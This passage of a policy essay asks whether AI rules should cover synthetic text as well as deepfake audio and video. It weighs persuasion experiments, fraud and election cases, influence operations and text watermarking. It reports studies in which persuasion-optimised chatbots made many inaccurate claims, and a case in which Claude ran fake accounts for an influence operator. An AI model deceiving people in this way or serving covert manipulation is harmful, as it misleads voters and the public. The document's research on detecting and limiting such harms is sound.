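If voters learn to trust an anonymous clip no more than an anonymous post, forgers can no longer exploit the special authority of recordings. In the last row of the table, another fake does no further damage to the evidence because anonymous clips no longer have any value as evidence. The case for a stricter rule would then have to rest on the use of a person's likeness.

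Rini answers that the change itself would do harm. Nobody alive in a wealthy country remembers public life without recordings, and she fears that people would become either too trusting or too suspicious while they adjusted. That argument justifies special rules only during the adjustment.

A more lasting defence is that rules could stop trust from collapsing by keeping fakes rare. In the example, cutting the number of fakes from 20 to one would raise the value of a video from 50 to 95 per cent. Cheng mentions that smartphone makers could also preserve trust by adding cryptographic marks to the pictures their cameras take. A forger could still film a screen showing a fake, but the mark would make a genuine recording easier to recognise. Writing has no equivalent, since a signature on a post can show who wrote it but not that the dinner conversation happened.

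### The screenshot again

Like fake screenshots, other written forgeries can gain credibility by passing as records. Chesney and Citron suggest that a crisis between Saudi Arabia and Qatar may have grown partly out of false quotations from Qatar's emir, which hackers placed on a Qatari news site. They also describe a Russian operation against Emmanuel Macron's 2017 French presidential campaign, in which the attackers stole documents, altered some and published the forgeries with the rest.

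One reply is that AI changes little here, because people have long been able to fake a screenshot with a simple template, and viewers should already be wary. Technology also changes how easy documents are to forge. Cheng notes that printed letterheads were once harder to forge than handwriting, but that cheap colour printing has reversed this. The reply is a reason to leave all forged documents out of AI laws, but it does not explain why a law would cover a forged message in a picture and not the same message in plain text.

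The distinction between testimony and evidence therefore supports a rule about false records in any form, including cloned voices, invented emails and fake official letters. Such a rule would probably exclude the written post, which rests only on its author's word. Even there the distinction is not entirely clear, because the post puts the hospital remark in quotation marks, which, as in *Masson*, present it as the speaker's own words.

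## The case that text is as harmful: experiments on belief and persuasion

A campaign can use AI writing without forging anything. The candidate's rival could set up a chatbot that discusses the hospital with anyone who messages it, instead of inventing a remark at a donor dinner. The chatbot could talk to a nurse about staffing and answer a farmer's doubts about cost, while holding thousands of other conversations. People who think the rules neglect text mainly have uses like this in mind. They see persuasion as the main danger of AI writing because it is cheap, adapts to its reader and can respond to objections. A law against faked evidence does not address that danger.

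Political campaigns already have the means to persuade voters with AI-written text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, and that some reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. Spreading disinformation on that scale used to require a large staff to write the messages.

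Persuading people is different from making them believe that something happened. Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. A viewer who watches Senator Bernie Sanders call for free public college can be certain that he said it and still oppose the idea. A voter who sees a clip of a candidate promising to close a hospital might believe the clip and approve of the plan, or decide that the clip is fake and still like her less. The argument that recordings serve as evidence is about whether people believe an event happened, while the argument about persuasive text is about their attitudes.

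### Whether people believe that the event happened

Wittenberg's team surveyed 7,609 Americans in two experiments in spring 2021. They used 72 short clips, made up of 48 professional political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each clip, they randomly assigned a participant to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the pictures, or see nothing. Viewers and readers then rated on a five-point scale how likely it was that the events had really happened or that the speaker had said the words.

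Viewers were more confident than readers, by 0.26 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.28 in the second. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. A gap of this size means that the average viewer was more confident than about 60 per cent of readers, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap.

This result supports stricter rules for recordings because it shows that people treat a recording as modestly better proof than a written account. But every clip was authentic, so the viewers' extra confidence was justified. Hendrix (2021) notes in *Video may be more believable than text, but not necessarily more persuasive* that the experiments did not test manipulated video. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Hendrix that the work had left him "less worried" about deepfakes but "not not worried".

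*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, compared deepfakes of invented political scandals with the same false stories in text and audio. The researchers made the deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. More than 40 per cent of a representative American sample believed the deepfakes, according to *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, an account from Lucas's university, WashU. Text headlines and audio recordings convinced people about as often. If that holds generally, a forger gains little by making a video, and how often people believe each format is not by itself a reason to regulate video more strictly than headlines.

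Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, help explain why real video might be more believable than text when fake video is not. They showed people 32 speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Half were real, and half were fakes in which software had matched the politician's lips to words he never spoke. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, an audio clip, a silent video or a video with sound, and participants judged whether it was real. The table shows how often they were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

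| Form of the speech | 501 recruits; actors voiced the fakes | 41,313 website visitors; actors voiced the fakes | 1,006 recruits; software cloned the voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video | 64–69% | 65% | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 83% | 74% |

People who read a transcript can judge only whether the words sound like the politician, and they did little better than guessing or, on the website, worse than guessing. A fake recording gives people more chances to notice a mistake, such as odd mouth movements or the wrong vocal rhythm. In these tests, fabricated text was the hardest to detect and fabricated video the easiest, which weighs against stricter rules for recordings.

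That advantage lasts only while the fakes contain mistakes. Participants identified 83 per cent of the fake videos when an actor supplied the voice, but only 72 per cent when software cloned it. Groh and colleagues made their fakes with 2023 technology, and only from footage of a man already speaking to the camera. To test the effect of flawless pictures, they also paired real footage with the president's own voice in half the clips and an actor's imitation in the other half. Participants thought they heard an imitator in 55 per cent of the clips when they had only the sound, and in 45 per cent when they could also see the footage. The footage therefore made them more willing to accept any voice, real or imitated.

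People scrolling through a feed are not usually looking for fakes. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. Participants voiced suspicion of 32.4 per cent of fake videos and about 6 per cent of real ones, compared with 7.3 per cent of fake transcripts and 4.8 per cent of real ones. Audio was close to text, at 13 per cent for fakes and 8.6 per cent for real clips. Laws that group audio with video therefore group forgeries that people often notice with forgeries that they mostly miss. On this evidence, the cloned-voice clip about the hospital is more dangerous than the video, because it has the authority of a recording and people are almost as unlikely to suspect it as they are a fake quotation.

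Older experiments on false video also had mixed results. Groh's team cites one in which people found three false news stories more credible as video than as text or audio, and another in which a deepfake produced no more false memories than the same story in writing. Most of these studies used only a handful of videos, so their results may depend on how good those fakes were.

*Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports from several studies that politicians can win support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. This benefit, called the liar's dividend, was larger for written reports than for video as of 2024, because people still gave video more weight. That supports the case for keeping fake recordings rare.

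### Whether the form changes people's minds

Wittenberg and colleagues also asked participants how far they agreed with each clip's main claim. Video moved attitudes only slightly more than the transcript, by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations in the two experiments, and viewers were only slightly more willing than readers to share the message. Across all 72 clips, video's largest advantage over text on attitudes was smaller than its smallest advantage on belief. Compared with seeing nothing, reading the transcript moved attitudes by 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, roughly half the effect of the video.

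WashU reports that the deepfakes in Barari's study made people think worse of the politician depicted, but other kinds of fake news and negative campaign ads had a similar effect. Groh's team cites a deepfake of a Dutch politician that was no more persuasive than its text alone.

These findings weaken the claim that recordings need stricter rules because they are uniquely persuasive, but not the argument about evidence, because a false belief can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. For example, a voter who believes a fake recording saying her polling station has moved may miss the election even though she still supports the same candidate.

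The experiments may exaggerate the advantage of video over text because they used transcripts, which are duller than newspaper articles or well-written posts. They may also understate it, because participants had to watch or read whatever the researchers assigned. On social media, people choose what to look at, and a video may attract far more attention than a paragraph. More than four in ten of those who agreed to join the first experiment did not pass its checks on video and sound, so the sample consisted of people able and willing to watch.

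### When the text can argue back

These experiments all used fixed text, so they cannot show how persuasive a chatbot is. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested this on 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

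Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points (41 per cent) more than its message did. For GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, the difference was 3.6 points (52 per cent). These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by between 10 and 11. AI text is therefore substantially more persuasive in conversation, although a single fixed message achieves about two-thirds of the effect.

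Tailoring arguments to the person mattered much less than critics of AI persuasion had feared. Researchers gave some models information about the participant, including political views, age and gender, and trained some on data of that kind. This made the models 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no method added more than one point. A chatbot's advantage seems to come instead from answering what a person has just said.

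Lin and colleagues (2025) reported experiments in *Nature* on whether chatbots can change support for political candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in the same journal, describes the experiments. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Three rounds of messages raised support for the candidate it argued for by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and people who had opposed that candidate moved most. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland. In a Massachusetts experiment on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shifts reached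 double digits.

Vargiu and Nai compare this with political advertising, which they estimate changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison is loose, because someone can move three points on a preference scale and still vote the same way. But it suggests that a conversation moves people more than campaign advertisements do. Wittenberg's team says that people hold firmer views about candidates than about issues, which fits the larger effect in Massachusetts. A chatbot might therefore change voters' views on hospital funding more than their views of the candidate.

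AI can produce more written argument than people, and a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that its arguments can also be more persuasive. The study compared AI models with human persuaders in live text chats, without telling participants which they were talking to. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for three weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied its replies, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments outperformed the AI's average once the researchers allowed for chance.

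With a good model, a campaign can now correspond with every voter more persuasively than any human the researchers tested. This is the best experimental support for the view that AI rules should cover text as well as synthetic images and voice.

### Facts, false claims and speed

The AI models were more persuasive because they supplied more information. In the 2025 experiments, telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling worked less well than facts and evidence, and moral appeals worked less well than the basic instruction to be persuasive. In the 2026 study, models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI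 to human message length and speed, its claims fell to about 12 per conversation and it only tied with the debaters they had coached.

The advantage therefore depends on long, fast exchanges. A 30-word post about the hospital is too short for a language model to use this advantage, and a person could probably write one that worked as well. A rule justified by these experiments would apply to conversations and have little bearing on short posts.

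In the 2025 experiments, accuracy fell as persuasion rose. Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of the models' claims overall as accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was told to concentrate on information and 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. About 30 per cent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, against an average of 16 per cent.

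The false claims do not appear to cause the persuasion. When the team told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. As Rand put it in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." In the 2026 study, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Unlike a deepfake, which depends on deception, a chatbot could persuade nearly as well by telling only the truth. A law against deceptive text would therefore reach some of these conversations but leave most of their persuasive power intact.

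A rule that covered only large providers would also miss some of the risk. The 2025 team took a small Meta model that anyone can download and added software that chose the most persuasive of a dozen candidate replies. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching a much larger commercial model at the time.

### Whether a voice or a face would add anything

If AI persuaded better aloud than in writing, that would be a reason to regulate synthetic voices more strictly, but few experiments have compared the two. *Future You* (2025) describes a test of a chatbot that plays an older version of the user through text, voice or an animated avatar. Persuasion, trust and engagement did not differ significantly among the three. But the experiment had only about 90 participants in four groups, including a control group, so it would probably have missed an advantage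 as small as the one Wittenberg's team measured. Talking to an imagined future self is also very different from arguing about a hospital.

The 2026 Hackenburg study leaves voice and video as open questions. It cites an experiment in which skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive, which is some reason to doubt that warmth and rapport would make a large difference. The findings on speed suggest that speech could even weaken AI's lead over people, because a 294-word reply takes about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace, and a canvasser can talk just as fast. If so, AI would outperform human persuaders most in typed conversation, which a law confined to recordings would not cover.

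### Paid participants, fading effects and real behaviour

Participants in the conversation experiments had agreed to take a paid survey. In the 2025 study, they could stop after two exchanges without losing their pay but continued for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so they were not simply enduring the task. Still, people who sign up for a study are more willing to discuss politics with a stranger than people going about their day. Nature Asia (2025) adds that the participants in Lin's experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. Their opinions moved anyway, but in real life people who expect persuasion can avoid the conversation.

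Reach can outweigh persuasive power. If a conversation moves a person by 10 points and a written message by 7, the chatbot has a larger total effect only if more than 70 per cent as many people complete the conversation as read the message. Few campaigns could manage that with voters who had not asked to talk. Video also has an advantage in reach, because viewers only have to pause while scrolling. Even a small advantage per viewer can matter if a clip reaches ten times as many people as a paragraph.

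The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Lin's team found that about a third did. When the 2026 researchers contacted their participants again five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. A chatbot that a campaign deployed in spring would have little effect left by November unless voters kept talking to it. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

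Changing an opinion is also different from changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments, by some of the same researchers, in which conversations with AI led people to take actions such as signing petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the size of the change in attitudes did not predict the size of the change in behaviour. Concentrating on information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour. The large shifts in the opinion studies may therefore be weak evidence of an effect on votes.

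AI can still move people to act. In the last of the 2026 Hackenburg experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had told the model to explain what each donation would achieve, which suits a request for money better than a general argument does. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

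How much these objections matter in the hospital example depends on timing. With three days left, fading hardly matters, because most of the effect of a conversation on Sunday would probably last until Wednesday's vote. Reach matters a great deal, because the rival's chatbot would have to persuade thousands of people to spend ten minutes typing to it before the polls opened, while the cloned-voice clip takes twelve seconds and can reach people who never chose to hear it. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about the recording for a last-minute lie, but more reason to worry about the text for a campaign that runs for months and can return to the same voters repeatedly.

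## Harms seen outside experiments, by form of content

An experiment can measure how much one clip or conversation influences a paid participant, but not which fakes people make outside the experiment or what their victims lose. Evidence of those harms comes from police complaints, abuse hotlines and AI companies' investigations of their own users. These sources cover some forms of content much better than others.

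### Sexual images of real people

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it, found 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to its report *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). It classed 65 per cent of the 2025 videos as category A, the most severe category in UK law. It assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic abuse.

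AI material is still a small share of the IWF's work. Its staff handled 312,030 confirmed reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse often show real, recognisable children, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026). An offender can adapt an image generator to a particular child with as few as 20 photographs and about 15 minutes of computing. Pupils also make fake sexual images of their classmates with simpler tools. In one Southern California case, cited by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in 2024, a superintendent counted 16 eighth-grade victims and five "egregiously involved" pupils. In Britain, children made 420 reports in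 the first half of 2026 about sexual images of themselves that they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may not have involved AI.

This harm does not depend on deception. A girl suffers when classmates share a fake nude picture of her, even if they all know it is fake, so a label would do little for her. A sexually explicit story about her, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover, can also humiliate her, but it does not show her face on a body. The closest written equivalent the IWF describes is a type of chatbot service that encourages users to act out abuse scenarios. IWF analysts found AI-generated abuse images on such services, and the IWF's count includes those images but not the conversations.

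Offenders can also exploit the liar's dividend. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which someone accused of abusing a child claims that AI made the evidence.

### The Hong Kong video call, and fraud by voice

In January 2024 a finance employee in Hong Kong received an email that seemed to come from the UK-based chief financial officer of his company, the engineering firm Arup. It invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. Police said everyone else on the call was a fake that the fraudsters had made from public video and audio (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

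The fraudsters had recorded the whole meeting in advance, so nobody on the screen could have answered a question. According to *LCQ9*, the Hong Kong government's written reply to a legislator in June 2024, they gave their instructions, ended the call on a pretext and sent further payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million). Fortune (2024) reports that he set aside his initial suspicions and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. The fraud lasted about a week.

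Arup's finances and computer systems were unharmed. Its chief information officer, Rob Greig, called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering" in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025). Police had made no arrests by early February 2024 and were still investigating in June.

The finance worker had good reason to doubt an email asking for secret payments, and the video call gave him a reason to stop doubting it. That fits the argument that people treat recordings as evidence. But the fraud also depended on text, since the fraudsters needed the email to get him onto the call and later messages to keep him paying.

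Such cases are rare in the police figures. Hong Kong's police have counted deepfake frauds separately since 2023 and had received three reports by the end of May 2024, including one in which a fake conference of nearly 30 minutes cost a trading company almost HK$4 million. They recorded none between January and May 2026, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). In the same five months they recorded 1,009 phishing scams, in which criminals pose as a trusted organisation to obtain passwords or money. But the city's 1,093 phishing scams in 2025 cost HK$110 million in total, Wong (2026) reports, so the single call to Arup's employee cost nearly twice as much as all of them combined.

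The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Victims reported losing more than $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. Reported losses from AI-related employment fraud, which includes applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, were almost $13 million. The FBI thinks those applicants mainly want access to company networks, so the financial losses understate the harm.

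The FBI does not separate losses by form of content, but the largest category of business impersonation relies heavily on email. American businesses lost $3 billion in 2025 to "business email compromise", in which fraudsters pose as an executive or supplier to redirect payments. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only $30 million of that, and the FBI says criminals in these schemes use chatbots to write emails as well as software to clone voices.

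An email from someone posing as an executive is convincing mainly because of the address or hacked account it comes from. A language model can improve the wording but cannot supply the account, whereas a cloned voice is itself the proof of identity. AI has therefore probably changed impersonation by voice more than impersonation in writing, even though criminals still seem to take far more money by email.

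### Phishing, romance and investment scams

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures, recording 22,364 complaints and losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over made about 14 per cent of these complaints but suffered 39 per cent of the losses. Victims connect only a small part of online fraud with AI, as a comparison of these losses with the FBI's totals for each type of crime shows.

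| Type of fraud in the US, 2025 | Total reported losses | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical or customer support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3% |

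Romance scams rely on long correspondence. The FBI describes criminals using AI chat generators to write dating profiles and conversation scripts. In investment scams, they use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once and make fake videos of celebrities and chief executives endorsing the investment. A victim might see such a video on social media and then exchange messages with the fraudster for weeks. The $632 million covers both the videos and the messages, and nobody can tell from the complaints how much of it to attribute to the writing.

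The scale of phishing supports the idea that text is the main form used in high-volume attacks. Hong Kong's computer emergency centre handled 9,764 phishing incidents between June 2025 and May 2026, 62 per cent of all its cases. In a recent simulation there, more than one in eight employees clicked on a malicious link, and nearly half of those then submitted personal data. Greig, whose company lost millions to a video fraud, still ranks ordinary phishing emails among the main ways criminals attack organisations.

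Criminals sent phishing emails in bulk long before language models existed. AI writing improved quickly in 2025, but Hong Kong's police recorded 60 per cent fewer phishing scams that year than in 2024. The average loss rose more than fourfold, to about HK$100,000, and the number of cases then climbed steeply in 2026. AI could have contributed to the larger losses by making messages more convincing, but so could better choice of victims. The police figures do not separate messages written by people from those written by software.

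### Election deception and the Slovak recording

Just after midnight on 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's election, Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister known for pro-Kremlin views, posted a clip on Telegram, according to the International Press Institute. In it, Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to tell the journalist Monika Tódová how he had bought votes in Roma villages. Both immediately said it was fake, though Tódová later said, "It sounded like my voice."

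The clip was crude, with poor-quality sound and subtitles over a still picture of the two supposed speakers, according to the International Press Institute. The subtitles let people read the conversation as well as hear it. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reports in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* that tens of thousands of people heard the clip and that it also spread by chain email.

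Two rules made the fake audio clip hard to counter. Slovakia's 48-hour silence before voting discouraged the media and politicians from debunking it. Meta's policy on manipulated media at the time applied only to video edited to make a person say words they had not said, so the clip did not break it, according to Vumetric's *Deepfake Election Interference in Slovakia* (2023). The policy treated audio differently from video, as AI rules now treat text differently from recordings.

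Šimečka's party lost to Smer by 18 per cent to 23. Smer's leader, Robert Fico, favoured closer ties with Moscow. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told legislators as fact that deepfake audio had "influenced" the election. The evidence for that is thin. Smer won the count after trailing in the exit polls, but this does little to show that the clip changed votes, because exit polls question people who have already voted. Anyone whose vote had been changed by the clip should have reported the changed vote, unless they hid it.

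Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, said the party's own analysis suggested it had done better than Smer among people who decided in the last days, even though the party had reason to blame the forged audio. If somebody hoped to put those voters off, he said in a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, "it just hasn't had that effect". *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper on the Slovak election, argues instead that the audio motivated disenchanted voters to turn out, but concedes that its analysis is speculative because data were lacking.

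*Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in a Harvard journal on misinformation, stresses the conditions that had already made Slovak voters receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. Smer and the far-right party Republika had been promoting the idea that the election would be rigged since early 2023, and 53 per cent of Slovaks believed that someone could manipulate it, according to CEDMO, a research network on disinformation in central Europe. Months of such talk had prepared listeners for the recording, so any effect it had depended partly on claims that didn't need AI.

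AI-generated content also did less harm in the 2024 elections than predicted. The Munich Security Conference noted that the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-generated misinformation as the second most likely cause of a global crisis that year. Simon and Altay (2025) found in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the large effects people had feared from generative AI did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Their finding is evidence against panic over synthetic text as well as synthetic images and voice. The best-known cases, one in Slovakia and the Biden robocall in New Hampshire, both involved audio, but nobody has shown that either changed an election result.

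### Covert influence and mass comments

Covert influence campaigns use accounts that pose as ordinary people, and much of what those accounts post is text. In May 2024 OpenAI published *AI and Covert Influence Operations*, which described five campaigns it had cut off, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators used OpenAI's models to write comments and articles in several languages, invent names and biographies for accounts, and debug code. They mixed this material with human-written text and memes copied from the internet. OpenAI rated none of the campaigns above 2 on a six-point scale of impact, where 2 means that a campaign posted on several platforms but didn't reach genuine communities.

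Google found similar uses of its Gemini models in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), with Iranian groups accounting for three-quarters of the use by influence campaigns. In *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks Across Platforms* (2025), Anthropic described a more automated case, in which a commercial operator used Claude to manage more than 100 fake accounts and decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, though no post went viral. These reports date from 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since, so the campaigns' weak results are weak evidence that similar campaigns would fail now.

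Campaigns also use sound. In 2024 the security company Recorded Future identified a Russian campaign that added AI-generated voice-overs to videos imitating news reports. But replies to thousands of strangers on social media are mostly text.

The same is true of public consultations, in which officials read and count written comments. When the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. This did not require a language model, but researchers could identify many of the fakes by their repeated wording.

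In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments, which he submitted to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments it received. People he asked to tell them from human comments did no better than guessing. He then informed the agency and withdrew them. If he hadn't, the agency might have counted them as public opinion.

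### What people notice and count

Fakes can be counted only if someone suspects them. In the experiments by Groh and colleagues, people suspected fake videos far more often than fake transcripts. A woman who sends money after hearing her son's voice on the telephone, then finds him safe at home, knows that the voice was an imitation. If she loses the money to a stranger she met on a dating site instead, she may never learn whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

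The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if the information in it refers to AI, so the count misses AI-written messages that nobody recognised as such. The bureau sees the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The definition can also inflate the count, because someone who paid for shares in a non-existent AI company or for a non-existent "trading bot" could reasonably mention AI in the complaint even if the fraudster had generated nothing with it.

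Hong Kong's police count deepfake frauds but not AI-assisted crimes in general. In July 2026 a legislator asked how many blackmail cases had involved synthetic text, images, audio or video. According to the government's *LCQ11*, the police had received 2,143 blackmail cases since January 2025 but kept no separate count of those involving AI, because they regard AI as a tool, not a type of crime.

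Some synthetic recordings go uncounted too. Greig believes that frauds like the one against Arup happen more often than people realise. IWF analysts often recognise an abuse image as synthetic only because they already know the child in it from older material, so they probably miss some of the others. AI developers can catch written propaganda that a reader would never suspect, because they can see what their customers request, but they cannot see what people do with models when they run them on their own computers.

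Legislators have been shown the same imbalance. The California committee's June 2024 analysis gave these examples of damage done by AI: sexual images of Taylor Swift and of schoolchildren, the Hong Kong call, the Slovak audio, the Biden robocall and invented pictures in campaign advertisements. None was a piece of writing. The committee gave a technical reason for leaving text out of the bill, but a legislator who read those examples would hardly have thought the omission mattered.

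The unrecorded harm from synthetic text is not necessarily enormous, because much phishing, propaganda and romance fraud would have happened without AI. The relevant figure is the additional harm, which none of these sources measures. The uncertainty is greatest for harms that mainly involve text.

| Harm | Text | Still images | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people | No close equivalent; some chatbots simulate abuse | A main form | Cloned children's voices in some videos | A main form; 3,443 AI child abuse videos found in 2025 |
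| Voice and video fraud | Emails and messages before and after the call | Altered "proof of life" photographs in sham kidnappings | Main form in family-emergency scams; over $5 million in US losses in 2025 | Few known cases, but one cost US$25.6 million |
| Phishing and romance scams | Main form; AI's share unknown | Fake profile pictures | Occasional calls | Fake celebrity endorsements in related investment scams |
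| Election deception | Common with or without AI; rarely counted | Altered photographs of candidates | Best-known cases; no proven effect on a result | Fake or altered campaign clips |
| Covert influence and mass comments | Main form; AI's share unknown | Memes | AI voice-overs | Imitation news reports |

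## The case that text cannot be reliably marked or detected

Software has difficulty telling which text a language model wrote, which keeps police from measuring how much phishing and propaganda comes from these models. California's legislative staff gave the same difficulty as their reason for dropping text from SB 942. The trade associations that opposed the bill claimed that no program could watermark text at all, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text. The remaining objection is that a text watermark needs a fairly long passage and weakens when people edit the text, and that software that judges by style alone sometimes mislabels human writing as AI-generated.

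### Why an image has more room for a mark

A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contains about 3.1 million numbers, one each for the red, green and blue in every pixel. A watermarking program can shift many of these numbers by amounts too small to see and repeat the signal across the picture so that part of it survives cropping.

A 200-token passage offers only 200 choices for placing a watermark. Readers see every one, and the context largely determines many of them. After "the intensive care", a model writing about a hospital will almost always continue with "unit", and a watermark that forced a different word would spoil the sentence. Mathematics, quotations and computer code leave even less freedom.

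Text loses its metadata when people copy it, so a watermark in the choice of words is the only mark that can remain when someone pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into an email.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one partly at random. A watermark makes that random choice follow a pattern that only someone with a secret key can recompute. *Watermarking* (Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri, 2026) describes a simplified version of SynthID-Text, the method Google uses in Gemini.

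The provider first chooses the key, in effect a long random number. Before the model picks each token, the software combines the key with the four preceding tokens and uses the result to give every possible next token a score of 0 or 1. These scores look like coin tosses to anyone without the key.

The software then draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities and keeps the one with the higher score, choosing at random if they tie. Both candidates are plausible continuations, so the text reads normally, but tokens that score 1 appear more often than they would by chance. SynthID-Text runs several of these rounds, like a knockout tournament, with new scores each time.

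To check a passage, the detector needs the text and the key but not the model or the prompt. It recomputes each token's score and takes the average. Unmarked text averages about 0.5, because the key had no influence on it, and marked text averages higher. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, released in 2023 by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland, describes a related method that favours a keyed "green" set of tokens. The detector counts how many green tokens a passage contains.

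### How much text the detector needs

The strength of the signal depends on how much choice the model has. Suppose the model gives two tokens an equal chance at every step. In half the steps, the software draws the same token twice, and that token has a 50% chance of scoring 1, as it would without a watermark. In the other half, it draws both tokens, and there is a 75% chance that at least one scores 1. The average score is therefore ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.75 = 0.625, or 0.125 above chance. In general, this bias is a quarter of the probability that the two draws differ, so it falls to zero when the model has only one possible next token.

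Unmarked text can also score above 0.5 by luck, and a short passage can do so easily. To keep the false-positive rate below a limit α, Delbianco and colleagues flag a passage of *n* scored tokens only if its average score exceeds:

0.5 + √(ln(1/α) ÷ 2*n*)

With a limit of 1 per cent, this threshold falls to 0.625 at about 147 tokens. Marked text of that length passes only about half the time, because its average is as likely to fall below 0.625 as above it.

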